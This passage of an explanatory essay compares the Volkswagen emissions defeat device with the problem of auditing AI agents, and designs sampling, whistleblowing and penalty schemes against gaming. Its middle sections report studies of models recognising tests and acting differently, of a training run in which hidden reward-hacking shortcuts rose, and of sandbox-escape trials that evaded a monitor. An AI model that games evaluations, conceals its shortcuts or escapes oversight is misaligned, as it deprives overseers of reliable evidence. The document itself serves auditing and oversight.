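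Road driving is harder on an engine than a gentle laboratory test, and the third car's trouble with hills shows that this matters. But harder driving can't easily explain the Volkswagens' results, because the third car met the limit on the other routes. The team also started its road tests with warm engines, which should have made the road results look better, since the official test includes a cold start, when emissions are usually higher. Thompson and colleagues still warned against drawing general conclusions from three cars, and they could not have determined why the two sets of results differed by measuring exhaust.

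In September 2015, sixteen months after the report, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of cheating. By then the scheme had involved a dozen models and lasted at least six years. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) put the award for the road study at only about $69,000.

European officials already knew that laboratory results could mislead. A working group was preparing to add road tests to the approval process when ICCT (2014) published data from 97 trips in 15 diesel cars. After the scandal, governments and independent bodies tested many more cars and found widespread excess emissions, according to ICCT's *Reassessment of excess NOx from European diesel cars* (2023). A gap between laboratory and road results helps investigators choose which cars to examine, but it doesn't prove that a car's software detects tests.

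### What the researchers found in the firmware

Contag and colleagues collected 926 copies of the software (firmware) for the engine controller, a small computer that Bosch supplied to Volkswagen. The copies came from Volkswagen's portal for repair shops and from enthusiasts who modify their cars. The researchers found a potential "defeat device", the legal term for something that weakens emission controls in normal driving, in 406 of them.

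When the engine started, the software checked that temperatures and air pressure were within a range that a laboratory would meet. It then compared the distance travelled over time with upper and lower limits around up to seven official test patterns. The car kept its test settings as long as it stayed within the limits of at least one pattern. Once it was outside all of them, the software switched to settings for normal driving, which could change the fuel injection and reduce the exhaust gas recirculation that keeps nitrogen oxides down.

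Bosch's documentation called this test the "acoustic condition", a name unlikely to alarm someone skimming the code. The software treated the car as undergoing an emissions test until it could rule that out, so a laboratory was very unlikely to catch it. Firmware for the Volkswagen Passat from December 2014, when California's regulator was already investigating, added a check of the steering wheel's angle.

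### Testing behaviour and reading code

The road tests gave strong evidence that something was wrong but didn't reveal the cause. The firmware showed the cause and made an innocent explanation hard to believe, because making an engine quieter doesn't require seven official test patterns. Reading the code also let Contag and colleagues follow the device across eight years of versions, which they estimated was at least a hundred times faster than laboratory testing.

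The researchers had the advantage of knowing what to look for, because Volkswagen had already admitted the cheating and technical documents that aren't normally public were circulating among car enthusiasts. Their automatic tool finds only devices that compare time with distance. It would miss the simpler device they report finding by hand in the Fiat 500X, which cuts back a cleaning process 26 minutes and 40 seconds after the engine starts. Fiat Chrysler had denied that its diesels could detect a laboratory test.

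Bosch wrote the software, and each car maker then chose its own settings. In six copies of the software from April 2013 for the Amarok, a Volkswagen pickup, the test detection was present but switched off. Someone who read the code but not the settings couldn't have told those trucks from the ones that cheated.

Kirill Levchenko, one of the researchers, said in UC San Diego's press release about the study, "Dynamometer testing is just not enough anymore." (A dynamometer is the set of rollers.) That is a fair conclusion, but reading code wouldn't have been enough either. It is better to start with behaviour in real use, which can expose a problem that nobody has thought of, and then read the code to find out how the problem arose.

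An auditor of the clinic's agent could follow the same sequence. If real patients fared worse than test accounts, she could ask for the agent's instructions, where a rule to favour new accounts in February would appear in plain English. If the difference came from the model's weights, she would have to rely much more on comparing behaviour, because nobody can yet reliably read such a tendency from billions of numbers.

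### Llama 4 on the leaderboard

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weights model. Meta had also submitted a different version to LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, and that version ranked second. Meta's announcement described it as an experimental chat version, but many readers missed this. When LMArena ranked the released model a few days later, it came in around 32nd.

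LMArena changed its rules and said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to suit human preferences. Meta denied a separate rumour that it had trained its models on test questions. It would be too strong to call the customisation fraud, since Meta had disclosed that the ranked model differed from the released one. But users could learn very little from the ranking about the model they were getting.

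Comparing hashes would have solved this problem, because the tested weights and the released weights were different files. It would not have caught Volkswagen, whose cars ran the same firmware in the laboratory and on the road. A service that swaps its model only when it detects a substitution test is an intermediate case, and attestation could catch it if it covered every request.

### Models that recognise tests

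A model can treat a test differently from real use without being programmed to. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 transcripts and prompts, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.83 means that, given one example of each kind, the model would rate the evaluation as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time.

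Recognising a test matters only if it changes how the model behaves. Later that year, Bronson Schoen and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, found evidence that it does. In experiments that varied models' awareness of being evaluated, awareness reduced the rate of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, and unawareness increased it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found that models sometimes behave differently when they are monitored, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's work.

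A little arithmetic shows how far this could distort a result. Let *m* be the share of real cases that an agent mishandles and *r* the share of tests that it recognises. If it makes no mistakes in the tests it recognises and behaves as usual in the rest, the tester will see a failure rate of

(1 − r) × m

The testing firm tried the clinic's agent on 1,000 made-up cancellations and found five mistakes, a rate of 0.5%. If the agent had recognised 80% of them as tests, the true rate would be 0.5% / 0.2 = 2.5%, or one patient in 40 instead of one in 200. The 80% is only an example, because no one has measured *r* for an agent like this, but it shows why a low failure rate on obviously artificial cases deserves some suspicion.

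### When written reasoning stops being a clue

Testers often learn that a model has recognised a test by reading its written reasoning. The same text can reveal that a model took a shortcut by satisfying an automatic grader without doing the task properly. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports on research suggesting that monitoring can fail when this reasoning is the main evidence.

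Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives an unusually clear example, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). In a small training run, separate from Google's products, a penalty for shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

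If the run began with 100 shortcuts and shortcuts rose in line with the signs of them, there were 126 by the end. Someone who relied on the reasoning would have missed about 11 at the start and 46 at the end. Someone who only counted suspicious words would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use the episode to explain why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

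Other factors are also making reasoning less dependable. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (December 2026) report AISI's results from testing models before release. They call an agent monitorable to the extent that it can be caught doing something undesirable, and they conclude that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

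In one of their tests, according to 凤凰网, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For earlier models the limit was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

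The institute also told models to try to escape from simulated sandboxes, isolated environments that limit what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but couldn't read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. A newer model, which AISI identifies only by a code name, escaped unnoticed in 32% of its attempts, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

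Transcripts still have value despite these results, and AISI still considers monitoring useful. Incriminating reasoning in a transcript remains good evidence of misconduct, but its absence is weaker evidence of good conduct than it used to be. This makes independent records of an agent's actions more valuable.

### Checks that are hard to prepare for

Volkswagen's software had to detect during each drive whether the car was being tested. An auditor can prevent an AI agent from doing the same by checking real use afterwards. If in April she draws a random sample of March's refund decisions, the agent couldn't have known which ones she would read, because nobody knew when it made them. The hosting firm couldn't have given those cases special treatment either, so it would have to treat every customer properly or falsify the records.

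She could also compare the sample with the staged test. If the agent mishandled 25 of 1,000 real cases but only five of 1,000 made-up ones, chance would be a very poor explanation for the difference. She would still have to consider whether the agent did worse because real cancellations are messier, as the West Virginia team had to consider whether hills explained its results.

A serious drawback of relying on evidence from real use is that the situations that matter most may be rare, and some are too dangerous to wait for. The clinic may go years before a thief tries to trick its agent into handing over patients' files. An auditor needs staged tests for such attacks, preferably unannounced and mixed in with ordinary messages. A sample of real use also can't reveal actions missing from the records it was drawn from.

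Evidence from other parties makes gaming harder because a cheat has to fool all of them. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers for checking large AI projects in rival countries: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. If each had only a 30% chance of exposing a violation, and they really were independent, at least one would do so with a probability of

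1 − 0.7⁶ ≈ 88%

Most of these measures would be excessive for a dental clinic's agent, but a whistleblower programme would be practical. Baker and colleagues note that such programmes need no new or complex technology. Somebody at the hosting firm has to write the instruction about new accounts, and that person could report it. The programme's effectiveness depends on how many people know about the instruction and how loyal they are to the firm.

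Gaming by the checker calls for different remedies. Rotating auditors didn't stop false reports in Gujarat, and it does little anywhere if the next auditor also needs to please the firm. Surprise rechecks by someone else address the problem more directly. Brundage and colleagues would also have auditors choose their own measures instead of accepting the company's, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They want audit findings to expire automatically when an important assumption stops being true, so that a company couldn't keep advertising a pass given to its old model.

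### Making gaming cost more than it earns

Even a good check will miss some gaming, so penalties have to make up the difference. A firm that cares only about money will be deterred if

p × F > G

where p is the chance of detection, F the penalty and G the gain. If gaming a check would earn the hosting firm $1 million and the chance of detection is 10%, the penalty has to be more than $1 million / 0.1 = $10 million.

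| Chance of detection | Penalty needed to deter a $1 million gain |
|---|---|
| 1% | More than $100 million |
| 10% | More than $10 million |
| 50% | More than $2 million |
| 72% | More than about $1.4 million |

The last row shows the firm's position if the $1 million took a year to earn and an auditor checked independently every month, with a 10% chance of detection each time (1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 72%). More frequent checks can therefore replace a very large fine. By the same formula, with a 10% chance of detection, the $1 million maximum penalty for a first violation of New York's RAISE Act would deter a company only if it stood to gain less than $100,000. That isn't much for companies with revenue of over $500 million, although bad publicity would also be a deterrent.

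Contag and colleagues observe that regulators had to rely on heavy fines because laboratory tests could hardly ever expose a defeat device. The fines weren't always heavy. From 1991 to 1995, General Motors sold Cadillacs whose software changed the fuel mixture when the air conditioning was on, which it never was during official tests. The company paid an $11 million fine, or roughly $23 for each of the about 470,000 cars it recalled. Volkswagen agreed in 2017 to pay $4.3 billion in American criminal and civil penalties over about 590,000 cars, or around $7,300 each. Penalties that large might have deterred a manufacturer, but only if it had expected to be caught.

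Large penalties are dangerous when checks make mistakes. Suppose a check wrongly accuses 1% of honest firms. With a $10 million penalty, honesty then has an expected cost of $100,000. Because honest firms are also at risk, the gap between the two chances is what deters:

F > G / (p − f)

where f is the chance of a false accusation. Here that gives $1 million / 0.09, or about $11.1 million. A regulator should want a recheck and a chance to appeal before imposing anything like that.

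The calculation also fails when the operator can't pay. If the hosting firm has $2 million in assets, a $10 million fine is no worse for its owners than a $2 million one, since they would lose the company either way. The chance of detection would then have to be above 50%. Compulsory insurance would help by ensuring there was money to collect.

Anonymous operators are even harder to deter, because a checker has to identify them as well as detect the gaming. If the checker has a 50% chance of noticing it and a 5% chance of then identifying the operator, the combined chance is 2.5%, and the penalty would have to exceed $40 million. The person behind MJ Rathbun came forward voluntarily, which a fraudster wouldn't do. It makes more sense to prevent such operators from gaining anything, for example by having payment companies refuse agents that have no identifiable person or company responsible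 for them.

The formula also can't simply be applied to the agent, because a bigger penalty is of little use if it lowers the chance of detection. In Google's run, penalising the model during training made its shortcuts harder to detect, as the share that the model mentioned fell from 88.8% to 63.6%.

### Should the method be public?

The public official test let Volkswagen cheat precisely, which seems to support keeping checks secret, but it also helped expose the company. The West Virginia results were striking because the same cars had passed a known test, against a known limit, in a regulator's laboratory. If the method had been secret, outsiders would have had nothing to compare their road measurements with.

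Secrecy also tends to favour the companies being checked over the public. A company that is checked every year will gradually learn how the check works, and may hire former checkers. Patients, journalists and rival researchers don't get that chance, so they can't tell whether the check is any good or has become more lenient.

Publishing a test also lets researchers apply it to models that companies have already released. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro was better than later models at controlling what its reasoning contained, but that nobody knew this when it came out because the benchmark for measuring it didn't exist yet.

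An auditor who checks a random sample of real records can publish her method, including her measures and pass mark, in advance with almost no risk of gaming, as long as the draw itself stays secret. A hosting firm that knows she will check 5% of its refunds, but can't predict which, has a reason to handle all of them properly.

Staged tests are different because a published scenario is easy to prepare for. Developers might train a model on it, deliberately or by accident, and a model that has read many published tests may become better at recognising new ones. Publishing these tests in full would probably help a dishonest operator more than it helped critics. Brundage and colleagues want audit criteria protected against gaming, which justifies keeping the exact wording of expensive scenarios private while they are in use. A second checker should still be able to see them, and the first should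 publish them once she has replaced them.
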